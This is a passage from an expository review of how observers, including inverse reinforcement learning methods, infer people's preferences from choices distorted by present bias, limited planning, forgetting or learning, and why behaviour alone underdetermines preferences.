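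*Working Over Time* provides another test, because the students repeated the procedure in weeks 4 to 6. In the first round, they cut the day's tasks by an average of 2.5 when they revised their plans. The average over both rounds was 1.6, which implies about 0.7 in the second. This fits the idea that practice improves planning. But the offer of commitment also made the second round's revisions less likely to count, and Reddinger found that present bias is weaker when a choice may not count.

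Practice can also teach people about their own impatience. In *Self-Control at Work* (2015), workers whose output rose more as payday approached were more likely to choose contracts that cut their pay if they missed a target but never increased it. Their output also rose more under those contracts than other workers' did. The link between the payday effect and choosing such a contract grew stronger with experience. Noisy foresight alone can't explain why experienced workers would choose these contracts, but present bias can if workers gradually learn that they have it.

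## Inferring preferences from a biased agent's choices

An experimenter can choose which questions to ask, but more often an observer has only a record of what somebody did. Inverse planning is a method for inferring from that record what the person was trying to get. The observer specifies how an agent with given preferences, beliefs and biases would act, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations make the recorded actions likely.

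In machine learning, inferring an agent's preferences from its choices is called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists do much the same when they estimate dynamic discrete choice models. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that they independently arrived at similar mathematics. In both, the agent maximises a sum of rewards discounted at a constant rate and chooses by softmax, which means that an action's probability is proportional to e^(α × value), where α measures how precisely the agent chooses. If one option is worth 1 more than another and α is 3, the agent takes the better one 95% of the time. Economists usually attribute the remaining 5% to things that the agent can see and the observer can't.

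The method works on a large scale. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. According to Rawat and Rust, recommendations based on these preferences improved route quality by 16–24%. Travellers who pick a slightly worse road may well err at random, but people make many other mistakes in the same direction every time.

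### A smoker who wants to quit

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats her lapses as random errors may predict her behaviour well and still get her preferences wrong.

Suppose a cigarette gives her 4 units of pleasure now and causes 7 units of harm tomorrow, so she would be 3 units better off without it. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the cigarette is worth 4 − 7/2 = 0.5 to her when she chooses. If α is 6, she smokes on 95% of days. An observer who assumes she has no bias concludes from this record that smoking is worth 0.5 more to her than not smoking. He correctly predicts how often she will smoke but gets her preference backwards, and he becomes more confident in this mistake as he sees her smoke more.

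His mistake matters when she chooses a day in advance. She then values the next day's cigarette at 4/2 − 7/3 = −0.33, so she would rather go without it, but the observer expects her to want it. If he ordered her shopping ahead of time, he would keep buying her cigarettes.

### Building the bias into the planner

Evans and colleagues instead gave the agent a specific bias. Their agent moves through a series of states, choosing an action a in each state s and receiving utility U(s, a). It chooses by softmax, so it acts at random if α is 0 and always takes the best action if α is infinite. Without a bias, the expected utility of an action is its immediate utility plus the expected utility of what follows:

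EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there, and E averages over the possibilities. The time-inconsistent agent also keeps track of a delay d, which counts how many steps ahead it is looking:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

When the agent actually chooses, d is 0. Each imagined step adds 1 to d, so later utility counts for less.

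The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent assumes its future self will choose with the delay set to d + 1 and so will weigh outcomes as the agent does now. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0 when it simulates that choice, because its future self will treat that moment as the present. Both agents use d + 1 to value the consequences from today's standpoint.

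In the earlier gym example, the naive agent imagines making the decision at a delay of 1 and expects to exercise, while the sophisticated agent imagines making it at a delay of 0 and expects to go home.

In this formula, delay shrinks the differences in value between options while α stays the same, so a naive agent also expects its future self to choose more erratically than it will.

The agent can also be wrong about the world. In that case it assigns probabilities to facts such as whether a restaurant is open, updates them by Bayes' rule as it looks around, and averages its expected utility over them.

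### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues illustrate the model with two people walking through a small grid of streets. The grid contains a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops, D1 and D2, with D1 closer to the start. Alice sets out on the shortest path to the café, which passes D2, but she turns off and eats there. Beth takes a longer path and reaches the café.

Alice's walk is a poor one whatever she prefers. If she wanted a donut, D1 was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept going. It makes sense if she is naive. Suppose that a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while the café is worth nothing on arrival and 8 one step later. With k = 1, the options look like this:

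| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 3 | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50 | – |
| D2 | 4 | 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33 | 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 8/5 = 1.60 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 8/10 = 0.80 | – |

Alice sets out for the café by the short route. When she is one step from D2, the donut there is worth slightly more to her than the café, so she goes in.

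Beth has the same preferences but foresees this. For her, the short route leads to D2 and is worth only 0.33, so she takes the long one. If the long route were closed, she would go to D1. If the café were worth 9 instead of 8, it would be worth 1.80 to her as she approached D2. She would know she could walk past D2, so she would take the short route.

An observer who knew everything except the café's value could infer from Alice's walk that it lies between 4 and about 8.3. If it were lower, she would have gone to D1, and if it were higher, she would have resisted D2. An unbiased agent who walked straight to the café would reveal only that she valued it more than a donut. A bias can therefore make choices more informative, as long as the observer has modelled the right one. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) describes research that found the same advantage, and in which models of people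 as rational apart from noise did significantly worse than models with systematic biases.

### Applying Bayes' rule

An observer rarely knows everything except one value. In the model of Evans and colleagues, an agent θ is a combination of utilities, beliefs, a discount parameter k, a precision α and a type, which can be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination after the observer has seen the agent's actions:

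P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The first term on the right, which comes from the softmax formula, is the probability that such an agent would act this way. The second is the observer's prior belief in θ. Evans and colleagues gave every value within a fixed range the same prior probability, divided the ranges into a grid and calculated the result for every combination of values.

The calculation can be done by hand for the smoker. Suppose an observer sees her smoke on two days and, one evening, make a binding choice not to smoke the next day. He considers three kinds of person, all with α = 6. The first is the smoker described above. The other two do not discount; one values smoking 0.5 more than not smoking, and the other values not smoking 0.5 more. His priors make it equally likely that she would rather smoke and that she would rather not.

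| Kind of person | Prior | Smokes when choosing on the day | Declines when choosing a day ahead | Makes all three choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather not smoke, k = 1 | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Would rather smoke, no discounting | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.097 |
| Would rather not smoke, no discounting | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The probability of all three choices is the probability of smoking, squared, times the probability of declining. The posterior is this probability times the prior, divided by the sum of these products over all three rows, which is about 0.222.

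The observer should therefore be 90% confident that she would rather not smoke, although she smoked in two of the three choices. If he had left out the first row and given the other two equal priors, the same choices would have made him 95% confident that she would rather smoke.

Both kinds of person in the first two rows smoke on 95% of days, so the two cigarettes don't help to tell them apart. All the evidence that does comes from the choice she made in advance. If he had only watched her smoke, the first row would have stayed half as probable as the second, however long he watched.

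The result also depends on how erratic he thinks people are. If he assumes α = 3 instead of 6, his confidence that she would rather not smoke falls from 90% to 68%, because a single refusal could more easily be a slip.

### Testing the model against human judgement

Evans and colleagues got a similar result from their full model. They gave it three lunch choices by the same agent, who chose donuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's long route. The model inferred with probability 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This probability rose when they made very erratic agents less likely in the prior. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise, which left its predictions of later choices vague.

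They then showed the three lunches to 50 people and asked which place the agent preferred. The café got 54% of the answers.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because coin tosses could easily produce a split of 27 to 23. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but with 50 people that is about one standard error, and the margin should be about 14. The two figures also measure different things. If all 50 people had shared the model's 59% confidence and named the likelier option, they would all have chosen the café. Still, the result suggests that many people don't simply count how often an agent chooses each option, since counting would have led them to choose the donuts.

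In two other experiments, people were asked to explain the walks. In the first, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area, and they saw two of her earlier trips, which suggested she preferred the café. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's walk or Beth's. The highest-rated explanation was that she gave in to temptation for Alice, and that she was avoiding it for Beth.

In the second, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. Many suggested that Alice didn't know about D1 or liked D2 better, or that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The three leading explanations for each walk were the same for the model and the participants, and both ranked time inconsistency below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. The model ranked it lower because a biased agent takes these paths only if the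 utilities fall within a narrow range, as in Alice's case above.

These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those people make about a familiar situation. They don't show that the inferences are correct, because there was no real Alice whose preferences could be checked. People could be too quick to see temptation in what others do, and a model that matched them would repeat the error. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and name more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement as priorities for further work.

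The observer also has to list the possible biases in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the biases could be learned from data instead. Other researchers have kept the explicit model but replaced the discount function with a limit on thinking, memory or experience, and inferred the limit from behaviour.

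### Inferring how long an agent thinks

Softmax choice is a poor description of an agent that stops thinking too early, because under softmax an action's probability depends on how good the action is but not on how hard that is to discover. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate this with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It heads for the orange star when the path is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding the path takes more search. The orange path is no longer in the second case, so softmax noise can't explain the change. An observer who ignored the difficulty of the search might conclude that the agent's preferences had changed.

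Their solution is to treat the amount of thinking as a hidden quantity, the inference budget. The budget b might be the number of steps that the agent looks ahead. For an agent with reward function R, the probability of an action is an average over possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

The observer looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that together best explain the actions. This would normally be slow, because he has to plan separately for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid the problem by using search methods that can stop at any point with a usable answer. A search twenty steps deep passes through every shallower search, so it also gives him the plans for all the smaller budgets without extra computation.

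The first test used five simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a rule of thumb to judge the positions they reached. Jacob and colleagues fitted several models to the agents' moves and used the models to predict further moves.

| Model | Next moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| Search always 20 steps deep | 16% |
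| Softmax with inferred precision | 20% |
| Inferred budget | 44% |

The large gap overstates how well the new model did, because all three alternatives did worse than chance. The agents could move in only four directions, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

Jacob and colleagues recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, whereas the precision estimated with the softmax model did not differ significantly between the agents. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred values of the exits. The method was therefore better at inferring how far the agents looked ahead than what they wanted. The agents also searched exactly as the model assumed, which is the easiest case for the method.

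The other tests used human data. One used 948 games, with about 47,000 rounds in total, in which a speaker described one of three coloured patches and a listener had to pick it out. Here the budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player would interpret a word. The inferred budgets were plausible. Speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest pairs never did. But inferring the budget barely helped to predict which colour the speaker meant. Accuracy was 84.0% when the researchers grouped players by skill and 82.7% when they grouped rounds by difficulty, compared with 83.3% for a model that used only the words' literal meanings.

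In chess, the inferred budget was the number of positions examined. It rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The model predicted 44.2% of human moves, compared with 42.1% for a model without search and about 43.8% for the best alternative with search. Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so this test provides little evidence about inferring unknown goals.

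The method is appealing because it gives the observer another explanation for changes of plan. The patient agent from earlier, who could see four steps ahead, set out for a reward of 100 and switched to one of 110 when it came into view. An observer who inferred a budget of four steps would conclude that the agent had wanted the larger reward throughout.

### Inferring what an agent has forgotten

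Someone who goes back to a room she has just left may have changed her mind, or she may have forgotten what she saw there. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models the second case. Its agent stores what it observes, but the record decays. The agent forms beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to what remains, then chooses the best action given those beliefs, with some softmax noise. Its mistakes come from the damaged record rather than from faulty reasoning.

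The test used a simulated T-shaped maze. An object, such as a ball, lies in a room at the bottom, and the agent earns a reward by going to the arm at the top that contains the same object. The reward is larger the sooner the agent arrives. At every step, the agent forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability m.

With perfect memory (m = 0), the agent looked once and went straight to the correct arm. With m = 0.4, it stayed to collect several sightings. This is sensible, because one sighting has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps, while the chance that at least one of five lasts that long is 70%. With m = 0.7, the agent forgot the object on the way and went back to check. With m = 1, it picked an arm at random without looking.

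An observer sees where the agent goes but not what it remembers. Zhu and colleagues infer both m and the contents of memory with a method called nested particle filtering:

1. The observer starts with many guesses about m and, for each guess, many possible versions of what the agent remembers.
2. After each step, he lets every imagined memory decay at its own rate and works out what an agent with that memory would believe.
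3. He gives more weight to the guesses that made the agent's actual move likely, and repeats the process.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with m between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The initial error had fallen by 90% after 45 moves, and after 100 moves the average estimate was within 0.009 of the true value. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the filter's estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because agents with similar memories often make the same moves.

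They also built a simulated assistant that used these estimates. It mostly left agents with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

The accuracy is impressive, but the observer already knew the maze, how memory decays and what reward the agent was after. The method therefore recovered a limit and a set of beliefs, not a preference. No people took part, and Zhu and colleagues say their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents.

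### Inferring the preferences of an agent that is still learning

A person may also choose badly because she doesn't yet know what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before finding that she likes thrillers best. Her tastes stay the same, but a system that recommends films to her sees only that her choices change. In their model, the learner finds out how rewarding each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

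How much the observer can infer depends on how the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a no-regret learner. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not making the best choice every time. It grows more slowly than the number of choices, so her average loss per choice shrinks to zero. The observer can do almost as well by assuming that her last choice is the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T).

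However, he may not learn anything more than her favourite. If she watches only thrillers, she may love them and dislike everything else, or she may enjoy all films equally. She has no regret in either case, and no amount of observing her will show which is true.

The second kind of learner chooses by softmax, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. Even then, she sometimes picks inferior options, but the worse an option is, the less often she picks it. The observer can therefore infer differences in reward from the share of choices that went to each option, by inverting the softmax formula. If α is 1 and she chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then thrillers are worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than documentaries. He cannot infer the overall level of reward, because adding the same amount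 to every reward would leave her choices unchanged.

Her early choices distort the shares, but the distortion fades. If she picks evenly among the three kinds for her first 30 films and then settles into the pattern above, the expected shares after 1,000 films are 59.2%, 30.1% and 10.7%, which imply differences of 0.68 and 1.03. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as long as the agent's average error does. They extend the result to agents that move between states, where the observer estimates the long-run value of each action in the states the agent visits.

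The observer needs to know α for this, and his estimates are least reliable for options the learner rarely picks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments. They also point out that their softmax learner isn't a model of bounded rationality, because she would eventually have to estimate every value perfectly.

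## Why behaviour alone does not settle what an agent wants

An observer who uses inverse planning must list the possible biases before using Bayes' rule to choose among them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such a list, an observer could learn nothing about what the agent wants, however long he watched.

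### Planners and reward functions

They start by dividing the agent into two parts. A reward function R represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains her skill, her ignorance and her biases, including hyperbolic discounting. Together they produce her policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what she would do in every situation.

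Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer already knows her whole policy π, which is the best data he could hope for. He still has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R from π. Whatever her policy is, one possible planner produces it from every reward function, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any of them.

Suppose that a person takes $100 today instead of $110 tomorrow. At least four pairs explain this choice.

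| Planner | Reward function | Why she takes the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for taking the $100, 0 for waiting | It is the best option |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for taking the $100, 0 for waiting | It is the worst option |
| Takes the $100 whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She has no preference |
| Discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day | Proportional to money | The $110 is worth only $55 to her now |

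Most people would find the last explanation most natural. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate, and show how to construct them for any policy. For the first, they assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If she plans on day 0 to wait for the $110 and then takes the $100 on day 30, this reward function gives her 1 for making the plan and 1 for breaking it. She gets what she wants both times, so there is no inconsistency to explain.

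Even a rational agent's behaviour does not fully determine what she wants. For example, doubling all her rewards would change neither what she does nor what is best for her. Watching her in more environments can resolve other ambiguities but not this one, because the observer already knows what she would do everywhere.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever a helper does, he could fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose he must choose between two options and knows only that one is worth 1 to the agent and the other −1. He could fall short by 2 if he picks one himself, but if he tosses a coin he falls short by 1 on average, which is half the largest possible shortfall.

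### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Any data has many possible explanations, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so the program for a planner and reward function that produce the policy can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so its program is only slightly longer than the policy's. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit the policy.

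Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a plausible pair is more complex, because it has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. Suppose the shortest program for her behaviour is a million bits long, and that a degenerate pair adds 100 bits while a plausible one adds 10,000. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so it favours the degenerate pair by a factor of 2^9,900. More observations can't reduce this factor, since both pairs predict her behaviour perfectly.

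They present this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their evidence is that people's biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. The first point is weak evidence, because the policy already contains all the behaviour those biases produce. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by running a planner on a set of goals. In that case, a plausible pair of planner and goals would be about as simple as the degenerate pairs.

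But simplicity would still not select the plausible pair. If we reverse the signs of all the rewards and have the planner reverse them back before using them, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants money from one who wants to avoid it and always fails. This result doesn't depend on the conjecture.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the plausible pair has a very short name, but they would have to know which pair was plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that run slowly, but the degenerate pairs can run almost as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't work either, because a planner could ignore rewards in half of all situations and maximise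 a made-up reward in the rest.

### What an observer could add

People often judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" might concern which things people are likely to want, or what counts as approximately rational. They compare the problem of inferring wants from behaviour to David Hume's argument that what is the case never implies what ought to be.

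An observer could assume that people are better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the planner that minimises its reward and the one that has no preferences, but not the one that gets a reward for whatever the agent does. The observer could exclude that one too by requiring the reward function to be much simpler than the behaviour. Many candidates would still remain, since people are better than chance at earning money, avoiding pain and finishing meals. A more specific assumption, such as hyperbolic discounting, narrows the range further but causes larger errors if it is wrong.

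Another approach is to study how people plan when their goal is known, then use the findings to interpret their other choices. In the shrinking task designed by Enke and colleagues, for example, any wrong valuation is a mistake for someone who wants money. This approach assumes that people have the goal they were given and that they plan in the same way elsewhere. The second assumption may not hold, since monkeys have discounted steeply in one task and hardly at all in another with the same timing.

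A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows how opposite goals can lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the probabilities, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the cards.

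In this case, an observer could learn more by looking at how Alice reached her decision. She was playing for money if she estimated her chances from the cards, but she wanted Bob to win if she estimated them from his manner and called because she expected to lose. However, the observer would need to know which process in her brain represented the chance of winning, and that also requires interpretation.

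The observer could also ask the smoker what she wants. But her answer is more behaviour, and a planner that minimises its reward would misreport its goals too. Armstrong and Mindermann's more practical worry is that people's accounts of themselves are unstable. They cite a study in which people's answers about their values depended on the order of the questions. In another, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. These findings show that self-reports can be unreliable, but not that they are useless. Treating a smoker's sincere wish to quit as evidence of what she wants is a normative assumption, but many people would accept it.

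The last possibility is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by training neural networks to imitate the planning of simulated agents with various biases. They too needed an assumption, such as that the agent was close to rational or that its rewards were known in some tasks. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the networks only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

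An agent's bias can make its choices more informative to an observer who knows the bias, as the walks to lunch showed. Chan, Critch and Dragan found the same advantage in *Human irrationality* (2021). They also found that mistaking a systematic bias for random noise could be worse than inferring nothing from the agent's behaviour.

### When the observer knows how the agent plans

Even an observer who knows exactly how an agent plans may not be able to recover her rewards, because even ideal, unlimited data may not single out one answer. This is an identification problem. Skalse and Abate studied it for agents who discount non-exponentially and choose by softmax, assuming that the observer knows the agent's discount function, her precision α, and whether she is naive or sophisticated.

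In their gym example, a naive hyperbolic discounter joins the gym and then goes home without exercising. The first row of the table below gives her rewards, and the second row gives different rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

| | Joining | Exercising | Later benefits | Value of joining, at the start | Value of exercising, once she has joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits from exercise | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
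| Just likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Going home is worth 0 in both cases. If α is 1, both women join 73% of the time and, once they are members, exercise 27% of the time, so no amount of data from these two decisions would tell them apart. Yet if every period counts equally, exercising leaves the first woman 14 units better off and the second 1 unit worse off.

The first woman intends to exercise when she joins but later changes her mind, while the second never intends to exercise. So even an observer who knows that the woman is naive and has a k of 1 can't tell whether her preferences have reversed. The difficulty in Strack and Taubinsky's theorem came from tastes that might vary, but here each woman's tastes are fixed.

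From softmax choices, an observer can learn only how much better one action is than another in the same situation. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can recover the reward function of a naive or sophisticated agent only up to an arbitrary number for each situation, subtracted from the value of every action there. Economists and computer scientists already knew of a similar ambiguity for exponential discounters, but it is less harmful in that case.

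The second woman's later benefits from exercising are 30 units lower than the first woman's, and her exercise is 15 units less unpleasant. For someone already at the gym, these differences cancel out, because 15 − 30/2 = 0. For an exponential discounter with δ = 1/2, they would also cancel out before joining, because 15/2 − 30/4 = 0. For a hyperbolic discounter, 15/2 − 30/3 = −2.5, so the two women value the plan to exercise differently before they join. The different rewards for joining then hide this difference from the observer.

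Skalse and Abate also prove that the observer cannot, in general, work out the best policy under a different discount function from the agent's. For example, he cannot always tell what would be best for a hyperbolic discounter if she discounted exponentially instead. If the two functions give the next period different weights, then for any reward function there is another that leads to the same observed behaviour but a different policy under the second function. This holds in almost any environment where every sequence of choices comes to an end. If the functions differ only at longer delays, it holds in at least some such environments.

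The same theorem applies to two exponential discounters with different values of δ, so the difficulty also arises without hyperbolic discounting, though it is easier to avoid in that case. An observer can judge an exponential discounter's choices by that person's own discount function because it ranks the same options consistently at every date, whereas a hyperbolic discounter's function produces conflicting rankings at different dates.

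These results concern what choices alone can show, and some of the alternative explanations are far-fetched. For example, few people pay for a gym membership because they enjoy having one. The observer could also change the options to help tell the two women apart. If the gym offered only a contract that forced members to exercise, the first woman would accept it 73% of the time and the second 62%.

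### Estimating β and δ from a sequence of choices

Usually the observer doesn't know the discount function either. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) examines when he can recover β and δ for a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent who chooses by softmax. The paper first proves that, without further assumptions, any β and δ can fit her choices perfectly. Once the observer sets the utility of one option to zero, exactly one set of utilities fits her choices for each pair of β and δ.

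Suppose again that a gym member exercises on 27% of days, that α is 1, and that the later benefits of 30 come the next day. The logarithm of her odds of exercising is −1, which must equal −cost + βδ × 30. The cost of exercising is then 16 units of utility if βδ is 0.5, and 28 if βδ is 0.9. She could be very impatient and find exercise moderately unpleasant, or be fairly patient and find it awful.

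To separate these possibilities, the observer needs something that changes her future rewards without changing how she feels about exercising today. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Suppose that on some days exercising earns her a bonus worth 2 units to her, paid the next day. If she exercises on 50% of those days, the logarithm of her odds of exercising has risen from −1 to 0. The bonus has added 1 unit to the value of exercising today, so βδ is 0.5 and the immediate disutility of exercising is 16 units.

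This gives the product of β and δ but not their separate values. Abbring and colleagues show that the observer needs data on at least three periods to separate them, because shorter data include no rewards that arrive two periods later, which have a weight of βδ². With two suitable exclusion restrictions, the number of pairs of β and δ that fit the data is usually finite. If the problem has no final date, that number is at most the square of the number of situations the agent can be in.

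Estimates of β and δ are likely to be imprecise even when only one pair fits. Suppose the bonus now comes after two days. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, the member exercises on 50% of bonus days, as before. If β is 0.556 and δ is 0.9, she exercises on 47.5%. The observer would need data on about 1,600 bonus days for this difference to equal two standard errors. In Abbring and colleagues' model, as here, β and δ affect choices so similarly that the data can determine βδ precisely but give little information about either one separately.

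Their own application was to purchases of margarine. A rival brand's price shouldn't affect how much someone enjoys the brand she buys today. But it helps to predict future prices, which matter if buying a brand makes her loyal to it. The data contained 3,400 usable comparisons of this kind, and Abbring and colleagues write that the two parameters were still hard to separate. (They left the estimates out of the version released in 2025 because they no longer had access to the data.)

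An earlier analysis of the same purchases assumed exponential discounting and found a weekly δ of 0.41. At that rate, a reward a year away is worth almost nothing. Shoppers probably care more about next year than that, but don't think about next week's margarine prices. If so, the analysts mistook inattention for discounting, much like the analyst in Gabaix and Laibson's model.

The method also depends on knowing that the agent is sophisticated. Fang and Wang (2015) proposed a similar method for partially naive agents and applied it to women's decisions about mammograms, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that the main proof was wrong. Abbring and colleagues suggest relying more directly on preference reversals or on people's willingness to restrict their own options. That would avoid some of the imprecision, but such willingness is also hard to interpret. Carrera and colleagues found that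 gym members accepted contracts to exercise less.

### Recovering beliefs as well as preferences

A person's choices also depend on what she thinks will happen, and doubt about being paid can look just like impatience. Someone who values $110 tomorrow at $99 today may have a daily discount factor of 0.9, or she may think there is a 10% chance that the money won't arrive.

Rawat and Rust explain why an observer can't recover an agent's discount factor, rewards and beliefs all at once without further assumptions. Suppose there are three situations with two possible actions in each. The observer can learn only three numbers from the agent's behaviour, which are the probabilities of taking the first action in each situation. But the observer wants to know at least sixteen: a discount factor, at least three rewards, and twelve probabilities describing what the agent thinks each action will lead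 to.

An observer can always find rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. If he sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she chooses it, a softmax agent with α = 1 and those rewards will behave exactly as she does. This method gives her a reward for whatever she does, and it fails when circumstances change. If she takes a long route to work because the short one is closed, the observer will conclude that she likes the long route and expect her to keep using it after the short one reopens.

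Rawat and Rust describe a similar failure in a simulated four-legged robot. One learning method successfully imitated the robot's movements, but the resulting behaviour was useless once two legs stopped working. Another method separated the reward for moving from the effects of having four working legs, and the robot learned to crawl. This method is guaranteed to recover the right reward only if the reward doesn't depend on the action itself and actions have predictable results. Neither is true of most economic choices.

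Economists usually deal with beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs from what happens. If the payer in the example always pays, the observer will conclude that the person who values the $110 at $99 is impatient, even if she distrusts the payer. Under this assumption, the observer also rules out false beliefs as a cause of abandoned plans before looking at the data.

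To recover the rewards as well, an observer can assume the reward for one action in every situation. In the gym example, if he knew that going home was worth 0 and the later benefits were worth 30, he could work out the other rewards. One study of people reading serial fiction assumed that giving up on a story was worth nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong assumed reward can still fit the choices perfectly while giving the wrong rewards and bad predictions.

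An observer who knows an agent's goal can also use its behaviour to infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe research by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win their service games. By setting the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer what players believed about their chances of winning with different serves. This still requires an assumption about how players plan. If they choose the best serve given their beliefs, a poor choice must come from a mistaken belief, but without that assumption it might come from a failure to think the choice through.

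More varied observations can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that if actions have sufficiently different consequences in two environments, observing an agent in both is enough to recover its rewards up to a constant. Their proof requires exponential discounting. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that watching experts who plan over different periods can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

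Some predictions don't require the observer to find the true rewards. If the gym in the earlier example raised its joining fee by half a unit of utility, joining would be worth 0.5 instead of 1 to both women, and the share who joined would fall from 73% to 62% for each. The observer could predict this without knowing which woman he was watching, but he would need to know before recommending a contract that forced her to exercise.

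## Which preferences count as the true ones

We can fully explain someone's behaviour and still not know what would be best for her. Suppose a woman decides on Sunday to wait for a reward worth 15 on Tuesday, but on Monday takes a reward worth 10 instead. The table gives three possible explanations. She may have present bias, with δ = 1 and β = 0.6. She may be patient but unable to foresee clearly what Tuesday's reward will be worth, like the agent in Gabaix and Laibson's model. Or Monday's reward may be worth more to her than she expected.

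| Why she takes Monday's reward | Her valuations on Monday | What the rewards are worth to her when they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 10 and 9 | 10 and 15 |
| Poor foresight | 10 and 9 | 10 and 15 |
| Changed tastes | 16 and 15 | 16 and 15 |

If her tastes changed, she was right to take Monday's reward, and holding her to Sunday's plan would have left her worse off by 1. If her foresight was poor, she would have waited if she had known what she was giving up. Present bias is the hard case, because she knows exactly what both rewards are worth and still chooses differently on Sunday and Monday.

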